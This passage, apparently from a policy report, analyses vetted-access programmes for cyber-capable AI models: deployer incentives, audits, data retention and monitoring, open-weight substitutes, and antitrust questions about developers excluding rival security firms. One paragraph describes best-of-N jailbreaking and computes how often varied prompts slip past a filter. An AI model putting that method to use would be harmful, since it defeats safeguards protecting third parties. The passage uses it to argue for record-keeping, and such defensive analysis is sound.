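where p is how much the precaution lowers its yearly chance of removal, V is what removal would cost it and C is the yearly cost of the precaution.

In the earlier example, ten deployers faced a joint suspension and none bought the $200,000 checks on end users. Suppose instead that the developer removes only the deployer whose users misused the model, and that the checks lower a deployer's own chance of losing access worth $5 million by 5 percentage points. The checks then reduce its expected loss by $250,000, which is more than they cost, so it buys them.

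A substitute can reverse this. If another model could do most of the same work, losing access might cost the deployer only $2 million. The checks would then save it an expected $100,000, less than they cost, so it would skip them. If the checks lower the chance of removal by 5 percentage points, they pay for themselves only when losing access would cost at least $4 million.

The deployer's decision depends on the value of access and also on how much misuse the developer can trace. Suppose the checks cut the chance of serious misuse by a deployer's users from 15% a year to 5%, and the developer traces half of all misuse to the right deployer and removes that deployer. The deployer's chance of removal then falls by 5 percentage points, from 7.5% to 2.5%.

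| Penalty | Misuse traced | Fall in chance of losing access | Value of access | What the checks save | Does the deployer buy them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of all ten | Not needed | 2 points | $5 million | $100,000 | No |
| Removal of one | 30% | 3 points | $5 million | $150,000 | No |
| Removal of one | 50% | 5 points | $5 million | $250,000 | Yes |
| Removal of one | 80% | 8 points | $5 million | $400,000 | Yes |
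| Removal of one | 50% | 5 points | $2 million | $100,000 | No |
| Removal of one | 100% | 10 points | $2 million | $200,000 | Only just |

If the deployer has a good substitute, the developer would have to trace every case just for the checks to break even.

These sums still leave out harm to strangers, which the threat of removal doesn't make the deployer count.

The deployer also has to believe the threat of removal. A developer may hesitate to remove a deployer that brings in much of its revenue or whose software protects millions of people. Suspending one team or moving the deployer to a lower tier does less harm to both sides, so the deployer has more reason to expect it.

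### What each control adds

A login that is hard to steal prevents some misuse even if the deployer has little fear of removal. It also helps to show who was responsible. A company can plausibly blame an outsider when someone misuses a leaked password, but this is harder if every login needs an employee's physical security key. Access keys for software are weaker evidence, because anyone with a copy can send requests. Anthropic requires customers with Red Team or Specialized Access to turn these keys off in its console.

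Limiting which functions people can use reduces the damage that a careless deployer or a thief can do. OpenAI's approval for Daybreak takes effect only after an administrator enables it for particular users or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, users also have to switch it on before making a request. Anthropic advises customers to keep Specialized Access for the small group whose work Red Team Access still blocks. If a company with 1,000 employees gives a capability to 25 of them, a thief who steals a random employee's login has a 1 in 40 chance of getting that capability. But limits that make access less useful also weaken the threat of removal, because the deployer has less to lose.

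Separate identifiers for end users can show that one of a deployer's thousand customers sent all the suspicious requests. The developer can then ask the deployer to drop that customer instead of removing the deployer. But if the developer never does more than this, the deployer loses only one customer and has little reason to check the next. Identifiers are also only as reliable as the deployer's checks, because a deployer that doesn't verify its customers may give the same attacker ten identifiers.

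Stored records let the developer connect requests that reveal little individually. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one will work. If a filter had an independent 99% chance of stopping each version, an attacker who sent 300 would have a 95% chance of getting at least one through. A developer that had kept the roughly 297 blocked versions could easily recognize the attack.

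Anthropic normally deletes these records after 30 days, unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. If a victim discovers a break-in after 45 days and the systems didn't flag the requests at the time, the developer may no longer have the records needed to trace it.

An audit can find carelessness before any misuse happens. Suppose the developer inspects one deployer in five each year and removes any that has no checks. Buying the checks then lowers a deployer's chance of removal by 20 percentage points, which is worth $400,000 even if access is worth only $2 million. Audits could therefore work where tracing misuse can't. But a deployer may prepare for the inspection and do little else. For example, it could keep a complete file of its customers' passports without ever asking what they use the model for.

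### Requests that arrive through a deployer

Suppose a security firm sends requests from 1,000 customers through one account, and one of those customers is an attacker. The developer sees a single user whose work is mostly legitimate. Removing the firm would cut off 999 honest customers, but while the developer waits for more evidence, the attacker can continue. An attacker who splits a job among three such firms is even harder to notice, because each firm sees only a third of the requests and the developer sees three accounts with no obvious connection.

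OpenAI avoids much of this problem by forbidding Daybreak customers to resell access or pass along outsiders' requests. Anthropic allows some products that clients use themselves but requires data retention for them. The firm offering the product must also name a security contact and a company officer who signs off on the product, so Anthropic knows whom to call when it sees something suspicious.

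Customers who use Claude through coding tools and other platforms built on it follow a link from the platform to Anthropic's own portal, where they sign in and apply. Anthropic therefore knows who they are even though their requests arrive through another company. It doesn't offer Specialized Access this way. On one of Google's cloud services, members of the cyber programme also have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use.

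These measures don't identify the customers of a deployer that secretly resells access. In that case, the developer has to notice that one account's activity looks like that of many people, which is another reason to keep records.

### Customers that don't want records kept

Under zero data retention, the developer keeps no prompts or answers once it has processed a request. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want this, but if the developer suspects an account of misuse, it has no past requests to examine.

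In June 2026, Anthropic ended zero data retention for its Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, and required 30 days of storage. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that some companies, including Microsoft, restricted their internal use of the models. On 19 August, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced a new system and let eligible customers use Fable without data retention until the system was ready.

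Competition probably contributed to this change, though Anthropic presents it as a response to customers. Record-keeping helps protect the public, but a developer that insists on it may lose sales to one that doesn't. Each developer therefore has a reason to require fewer records than it would if its rivals had to require the same ones. The exemption also favours large customers. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, the June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers.

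Anthropic's new system stores records in the customer's cloud account. The company's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that automated systems search these records for patterns across sessions and accounts, and send any warnings to the customer's staff. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, also searches records that OpenAI's employees can't read. The records stay either on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's, encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the company receives the type and severity of each alert but not the content. A project with zero data retention must have this system in place before it can use GPT-6 Cyber.

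Sending warnings to the customer works well when a thief has stolen an employee's login, because the customer wants to stop the thief too. It works less well when the customer's own managers are responsible, or when the customer could lose access by admitting the problem. OpenAI can act on its limited alert without waiting for the customer to admit anything. Anthropic's enforcement systems also still cover customers with zero retention, but the company doesn't say how much it will learn from a warning that goes to the customer.

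OpenAI's approach could produce more mistakes, since an authorised test may look like an attack to someone who sees only a category and a severity level. The customer can share the underlying records to show that it did nothing wrong. Honest customers usually gain by sharing them, so silence looks suspicious, but a law firm may stay silent because it has to protect its clients' secrets.

A developer can also use zero retention as an incentive. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company may withdraw its temporary exemption from data retention, including in response to misuse. This is a mild penalty for some customers, who can keep using the model, but it would be as bad as removal for a bank that can't use the model while Anthropic holds its data.

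### Removing one deployer or suspending everyone

After the US government's order of 12 June, every customer lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government lifted the order on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). MeriTalk reports that Anthropic had first agreed to strengthen its cyber safeguards and cooperate more with the government.

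A deployer with excellent checks lost Fable 5 for the same 19 days as a careless one, and neither could shorten the suspension by improving its conduct. The suspension therefore gave deployers almost no reason to improve their safeguards, though it may have given Anthropic a strong reason to improve its own.

Collective penalties work better when the members of a group can watch each other. The administrators of a single company can see which colleagues have access, but ten competing deployers can't read one another's records. Anthropic uses a collective penalty within individual organisations. If an organisation exceeds the user limit for Red Team or Specialized Access, all its workspaces lose access until it removes the extra users. The console displays the number of users, so the penalty is easy to avoid.

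The threat of individual removal also encourages deployers to hide misuse. Suppose a deployer learns that an employee has used the model to attack a stranger's network, and there is a 50% chance that the developer will find out anyway. If the developer removes every deployer involved in misuse, staying silent costs the deployer $2.5 million on average, while reporting the attack costs it the full $5 million. To encourage reporting, the developer would have to keep more than half of the deployers that come forward. It could still require those deployers to dismiss the employees responsible and fix the checks that failed.

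### How substitutes weaken the threat

A deployer that loses access could switch to a rival developer's restricted model, a filtered model on general sale or an open-weight model. Access is worth the difference between what the deployer earns with its current restricted model and what it could earn with the best of these alternatives.

A rival's model may be the closest substitute, but it isn't always available. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that while Anthropic's models were suspended in June, the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Developers could strengthen the threat of removal by telling each other whom they had removed. A careless deployer would then risk losing every restricted model at once, but a single developer's mistake could do the same to an honest deployer.

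A developer that removes a deployer cannot stop it from using open-weight models. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that these models lag the frontier in hacking by four to seven months. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. For AI in general, AISI cites outside data showing a gap of four to eight months.

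The cyber estimate comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI gives the longer tests less weight because it has fewer of them. The longer tests also have no active defenders trying to stop the attack.

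The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either version of Opus and $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, but that model didn't get as far.

Access to a restricted model can be worth much less if an equally good open-weight model soon appears. Suppose access earns a deployer an extra $500,000 a month until then. If the open-weight model takes ten months to appear, removal on the first day costs the deployer $5 million, and the deployer buys the checks in the earlier example. If it takes seven months, removal costs $3.5 million and the checks save only $175,000. If it takes four, they save $100,000. The deployer wouldn't buy the checks in either of the two shorter cases, and it has less to lose from removal with each month that passes.

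But a removed deployer also loses access to later models. If its clients always want the best tool available, it will stay several months behind its competitors, and that could hurt it far more than waiting for one substitute. A company that only wants to confirm suspected bugs may need nothing better than today's model. The threat of removal therefore has more force against a firm that sells advanced security testing than against a company that checks its own software.

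The four-to-seven-month lag also may not apply to Mythos. AISI's comparisons were with models released before Mythos Preview, and it warns that they don't predict how soon open-weight models will match the later jump in ability. At that lag, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos between August and November. The Decoder reports that when AISI and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks. If Mythos-level abilities take longer to copy than earlier ones did, developers will have more power over the customers who need those abilities.

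### What monitoring costs

Many of the companies that Anthropic consulted accepted the case for monitoring but still found retention difficult. When another company starts holding sensitive data, these companies may have to notify their own customers and change contracts. Some rules also restrict who may read legal documents or reports on drug safety. Anthropic says that only a small group of approved reviewers can read retained conversations, and only for reasons such as an automated warning, and that each access goes into a log they can't alter. These protections are useful, but they don't help a lawyer who isn't allowed to show a document to any outsider.

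Monitoring security work creates a further danger because the records could be very useful to a thief. A month of a bank's conversations with a restricted model might describe dozens of flaws that the bank hasn't fixed yet. Keeping records in each customer's own cloud at least avoids collecting many companies' flaws in one place. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that open models offer stronger privacy, because a deployer can run them without showing the developer anything. Overly intrusive monitoring could push sensitive work to models that no developer can monitor.

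False alarms interrupt honest work and can also weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose access will earn a deployer A dollars a year for as long as it lasts, the interest rate is r, and h is the yearly chance of losing access through no fault of its own. The value of access is then

A/(r + h)

If A is $250,000, the interest rate is 5% and there are no wrongful removals, access is worth $5 million. If the yearly chance of wrongful removal is 7.5%, access is worth only $2 million, and the deployer stops buying the checks. The value would fall by the same amount if the deployer expected the same yearly chance of a government ending its access.

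Most false alarms have milder consequences, such as a blocked request. In September, Anthropic said that its newest cyber safeguards produced 60% fewer false alarms. Part of that reduction came from allowing Fable 5.1 users to look for software flaws, so the figure overstates how much the filters have improved at distinguishing legitimate work from attacks.

Deployers may also do less checking because the developer is monitoring use. Suppose a new filter blocks 80% of the misuse in the earlier example, and the developer takes no action over blocked attempts. The chance of successful misuse is now 3% a year without checks and 1% with them. If the developer still traces half of the successful misuse, the checks lower the deployer's chance of removal by only 1 percentage point. The deployer stops checking because the expected saving of $50,000 a year is too small to justify the checks.

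This isn't necessarily worse for the public, because 3% is lower than the 5% that the deployer's checks achieved without the filter. But two-thirds of the remaining misuse would be avoidable. The developer could give the deployer a reason to keep checking by counting blocked attempts against it, but this would make false alarms more damaging.

### Evidence on customers' behaviour

Anthropic reports substantial evidence of attempted misuse, some of it through stolen business logins. This supports its claim that monitoring can find problems, but neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's announcements include evidence that monitoring has made customers more careful. The clearest reported response is avoidance, with companies restricting their use of models that required data retention.

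Anthropic could learn more from the gradual introduction of its new system by choosing at random which eligible customers get it first. It could then compare customers that have the system with those still waiting, measuring how often thieves steal logins from each group and how quickly each group closes the affected accounts. It would need the same information from both groups, including customers that had been using the models with no stored records.

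## Safety reasons and commercial motives for restricting access

A developer that can remove a careless deployer can also shut out a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both sell security products and decide which security firms get their best models.

### The critics' argument

Critics of restricted access reason roughly as follows:

1. Security firms need the most capable models to compete.
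2. The developers that supply those models also compete with these firms.
3. Developers have wide discretion over whom they admit.
4. A developer can therefore keep out a competitor and call the refusal a precaution.

Anthropic's own tests suggest that a firm's access tier greatly affects what it can do with a model. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the company gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. The safeguards for ordinary customers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The model succeeded 4 times under Defense Access and 34 times under Red Team Access. A testing firm with Defense Access would struggle to compete with one that had Red Team Access if both relied on this model.

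Provos (2026), in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, reports reproducing Mythos-style findings with weaker Claude models and with GLM 5.1, an open-weight model. He argues that finding flaws depends mainly on how software organises the model's work. If he is right, restricting Mythos does little harm to excluded security firms but also little to protect the public, because both firms and attackers can use substitutes. Provos shows that other models can find serious flaws, but not that they find as many as Mythos does or exploit them as reliably.

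It is easier to show that developers compete with their customers. OpenAI uses the name Daybreak for both its access tiers and a set of products. It offers one tool that continuously scans code and prepares patches, and another that supports authorised security testing. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which also scans code. *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), an article from the American research institute Brookings, notes that Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to build a competing product with its models without its approval.

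The best-documented case of exclusion is that of Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool ran on a Claude model by default. In May 2025, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf. Less than a month later, according to *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it was cutting off access. A spokesperson said Anthropic was saving capacity for sustainable partnerships, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also had a competing tool, Claude Code. Neither explanation was about safety, so the case shows that Anthropic will cut off a customer for commercial reasons, but it does not show that Anthropic presents commercial motives as safety concerns.

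Safety and commercial motives were harder to separate in June 2026. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* reports that Anthropic quietly reduced Fable 5's performance when customers used it to build their own AI systems. The stated aim was to stop foreign adversaries and rival laboratories from improving their technology, but some customers suspected Anthropic of saving its best technology for its own products. After complaints, the company agreed to tell customers when a weaker model was answering. One critic also had a commercial interest. Martin Casado, an investor who had warned that only developers would soon have the best models, is on the board of Cursor, a competitor of Claude Code.

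Neither company promises to admit everyone who meets its published requirements. Some of Anthropic's partners already had security products on the way in August, but in October Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications from other firms to build such products on its cyber programme, even scanners that customers could switch on but not otherwise control. By December it was accepting applications from other firms for products with limited functions. The delay may have been ordinary caution about products that strangers would run, but it also gave Claude Security more time with less competition.

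These critics show that developers have a motive and an opportunity to exclude rivals, which justifies scrutiny. But none of them identifies a security firm that met a cyber programme's requirements and was kept out to protect the developer's own product.

### Concentrated power and equal treatment

The Stimson Center, an American foreign-policy institute, argues that restrictions concentrate control over AI in a few companies and government agencies, and that governments could use safety measures to discipline companies they dislike. Other countries may also turn to Chinese models because the June suspension showed that Washington can cut off American ones.

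Stimson would rather see the effort spent on patching and stronger defences. The backlog of unrepaired flaws supports that priority, but a developer can restrict a model and pay for repairs at the same time, as Anthropic has done. Stimson accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, and objects mainly to treating restriction as a long-term solution.

In the Brookings paper *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) propose a remedy for developers that compete with their customers. Developers could keep selling applications, because their skills benefit buyers, but could not discriminate unreasonably between customers in similar positions. Ramzanali and Wheeler compare the proposal to the duties lawmakers placed on railways and telephone companies. They think existing American law is unlikely to help, since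 even a monopolist may often lawfully refuse to deal with a competitor. They add that the European Union's Digital Markets Act already bans discriminatory access on some large platforms, but that the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI.

Ramzanali and Rajan have drafted an American law of this kind. Developers could still offer different tiers at different prices, but they couldn't unreasonably favour their own products or companies they had invested in. They would have to publish their policies on refusing service, and they couldn't use private business information from a customer's application to compete with that customer. That ban would be especially useful in a restricted programme, because a month of stored prompts might reveal how a security firm's product works.

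The proposal allows action against security risks, so a developer could still refuse a dangerous applicant. But it is hard to decide which customers are similar. A developer controls the staff and computers behind its own scanner and can reasonably say that an outside firm poses more risk. If that reason were always enough, the developer could justify almost any preference for itself. A better test would compare the developer's competitors with other outside firms that have the same credentials and controls.

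### The developers' reply

Developers reply that open access would help attackers. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June, it said that a general release of Mythos-level abilities required safeguards that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built. This is a good argument against releasing the model to everybody, but it doesn't address the complaint of a security firm that accepts the checks and only wants the same treatment as other firms.

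Access has also widened since April, from a few dozen chosen organisations to a programme that small security firms and individual researchers can apply to join. This is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep the model scarce. But Ramzanali and Rajan warn that a company may turn even a brief lead into lasting control of a market, so giving a firm access later may not undo the harm of excluding it earlier.

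Rivals have been among the members from the start. Anthropic (2026) names Google and two security companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, among its launch partners. Cycode, which sells tools for securing software development, says it has joined the verification programme too.

Anthropic doesn't exclude every competitor, but large rivals and small ones are in different positions. Google competes with Anthropic but also provides cloud services through which Anthropic reaches customers, so refusing Google would be expensive. In an article for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Singh complains that CrowdStrike got early access while smaller security firms didn't, and adds that Google could secure its browser before its competitors could secure theirs.

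Customers can also leave a developer that treats them badly. Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* reports that some founders and executives began using cheaper models after Anthropic launched products that competed with other software companies. Brookings agrees that customers can switch models for most applications, though its examples predate Mythos Preview. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, warns regulators against acting before they can identify real harm, because leading technology companies often lose their position quickly. His evidence concerns partnerships and investments rather than vetted access, but a rule designed for today's leading companies could easily remain in force after they lose that position.

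### Free-riding in competition law

A developer that had to defend its access rules in court might argue that the rules prevent free-riding. Manufacturers have used this defence for restrictions they place on dealers, drawing on Telser's argument about shops that rely on other shops' product demonstrations.

The leading American case is *Leegin Creative Leather Products v. PSKS* (2007). Leegin made women's accessories and stopped supplying a Texas shop that sold them below its minimum price. Since 1911, courts had treated agreements on minimum resale prices as automatically illegal. The Supreme Court ended that rule by five votes to four, with Justice Breyer among the dissenters. The majority accepted that preventing free-riding can justify a minimum price. Courts must now weigh each agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, and the majority told them to be more suspicious if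 the manufacturer has market power or if the dealers asked for the restriction.

The Supreme Court has been less willing to accept that competition itself is dangerous. The National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work, but the Court rejected that defence in 1978. An AI developer would therefore do better to show that its restriction helps firms provide useful, well-protected products than to argue that having fewer competitors makes the public safer.

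*Leegin* involved an agreement, and a company acting alone has much more freedom to choose its customers. Singh argues that Project Glasswing is a joint action because its members share information and best practices that outsiders don't get, and that a court might treat it as a group refusal to deal. But Singh doesn't point to any vote or agreement among the partners about whom to leave out. If Anthropic alone chose the partners, the claim of a joint refusal is weaker.

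European law is stricter about minimum prices, but it has long allowed selective distribution. In a 1977 case brought by the wholesaler Metro, the European Court of Justice accepted such systems if the manufacturer chooses dealers by objective standards of quality, such as the skills of their staff, and applies them equally to everyone. The test as it has developed also requires that the product need selective distribution and that the standards go no further than necessary.

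A system that fails the test may still qualify for an exemption if the supplier and the buyer each have no more than 30% of their markets and the agreement contains no serious restriction, such as a minimum resale price. Brookings cites an estimate that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on AI models in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. If a European authority defined the market that way and found similar shares in Europe, only Anthropic would exceed the limit.

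These rules fit a shop that resells amplifiers better than a firm that builds a model into a new product. A court might therefore not apply them directly, but they are still a useful standard. A developer that lists its requirements but keeps the right to refuse an applicant who meets them all would struggle to prove that it treats all applicants alike.

### What a developer would have to show

To use the free-riding defence, a developer would have to identify costly work that the restriction protects, such as the checks that approved deployers make on their end users. It would need evidence that the excluded firm would benefit from this work without doing its share, and that the approved deployers would then do less. It would also have to explain why a contract, an audit or a lower tier of access wouldn't solve the problem.

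The free-riding defence doesn't justify refusing a firm willing to pay for the same checks, since that firm isn't free-riding. The developer has a good safety reason to refuse a careless firm whose customers might attack strangers, but that firm is free-riding only if it relies on other deployers' precautions.

The defence is strongest when one firm's carelessness could get the model suspended for everyone, as in the earlier example of ten deployers. The developer could still require firms to run the checks and accept inspections as conditions of access. It would need another reason to refuse a firm that agreed to both.

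### A start-up that meets every requirement

In a hypothetical case, a start-up that sells a tool for finding flaws in hospital software applies for access to a restricted AI model. It meets all the developer's published requirements, including certified testers, secure devices and good references. The developer, which sells a similar tool, refuses the application without giving a reason.

The developer would earn $200,000 a year by serving the start-up. If it refused, its own tool would gain enough hospital customers to earn $600,000. The developer would therefore earn $400,000 more by refusing, even if the start-up is perfectly safe.

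Refusing access also benefits the public if the expected harm it prevents is greater than the value it gives up. If the start-up's tool is worth $500,000 a year more to hospitals than the developer's, and admitting the start-up adds a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million attack, the refusal is a mistake because the expected harm is only $100,000 a year. At a 10% chance, the expected harm is $1 million a year and the refusal is right. The developer gains the same amount from refusing in both cases, so a commercial motive doesn't show that the decision was wrong.

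The developer's record with other applicants would be more informative than a single refusal. For example, it might have admitted 90 of 100 qualified applicants that didn't compete with it, but only 8 of 20 qualified competitors. Refusing one competitor would prove little, since the developer also refused 10 firms that didn't compete with it. The difference in admission rates would need an explanation, but it could be an innocent one. Firms that sell security tools may do riskier work, so the comparison should cover applicants for the same tier with similar work and controls.

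It would also help to know whether the developer considered a compromise in which the start-up's own staff ran the model and sent hospitals only finished reports. If it rejected that arrangement while offering hospitals the same functions in its own tool, its safety explanation would look weak. The explanation would be strong if the developer had discovered that the start-up's owner once resold access to another model, although the published list should then have included past conduct.

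### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What the start-up gains | Cost in safety | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | It knows what to prepare and can point to unequal treatment | Impostors learn which evidence to forge | Small, once the developer has written them |
| Reasons for refusal | It can correct a mistake or supply missing evidence | A detailed reason may reveal a warning sign | A few minutes for each refusal |
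| Appeal | Someone else checks the decision | Some attackers get a second chance | Hours for each case, and more for complex work |
| Outside decision-maker | A competitor no longer decides its application | More people handle sensitive information, and the outsider may know less about the model | Possibly weeks or months |
| Non-discrimination law | It can challenge unequal treatment | A developer that fears a lawsuit may admit a doubtful applicant | Slow if the case goes to court |

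The start-up already meets the published criteria, so they can't settle its case. It needs a reason for the decision, and someone who can check whether that reason is true.

Appeals are not always available. In the forum complaint *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, OpenAI's support staff told the applicant that the programme didn't allow retries or appeals and that they couldn't override the result. Refusing retries and appeals makes decisions faster and denies attackers another attempt, but it also prevents honest applicants from getting mistakes corrected.

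The earlier example of 10,000 applicants gives a rough idea of how appeals might affect admissions and reviewers' workload. The ordinary checks refused 495 honest applicants and 90 attackers. If all of them appealed, and the reviewers admitted 60% of the honest ones and 10% of the attackers, 297 honest applicants and 9 attackers would get in. The number of attackers in the programme would rise from 10 to 19. At four hours each, the 585 appeals would take 2,340 hours, more than a year's work for one reviewer. Admitting one extra attacker for every 33 honest applicants may be acceptable in a tier for confirming suspected bugs, but probably not in one for attacking power grids.

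Developers can make the wait less damaging. Help Net Security reports that organisations applying for Red Team Access receive Defense Access during the review if they qualify for it. The start-up could then begin its less dangerous work, though it couldn't yet offer everything its competitors do.

Letting an outsider decide who gets access removes the developer's conflict of interest, but the outsider may have one of its own. *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that in June the US government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 companies and institutions. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including Cisco, had kept the preview version throughout, while the EU agency ENISA lost access. A government doesn't sell a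 competing scanner, but it has foreign-policy interests, so a European start-up might do no better under its decisions than under Anthropic's.

Developers could instead set up a joint body, but this might create a new legal problem. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. The case isn't about access, but if rival developers agreed to refuse the same start-up, the start-up could make a more direct claim that they had acted together against it.

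Singh suggests asking the US Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The letter makes a later challenge less likely but doesn't rule it out. The department issued such letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate. It could review how long a programme's exclusivity should last and what its members may share. Reviewing the whole programme once would cause less delay than requiring outside approval of every applicant, but the start-up still wouldn't learn why the developer refused it.

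For most tiers, a developer could first offer an internal appeal, decided by people who have no role in its competing product and can see how it treated similar applicants. An independent reviewer could then hear the few cases in which the refused firm is a direct competitor. This would add little delay for other applicants, and the refused firm could keep its lower tier while it waited.
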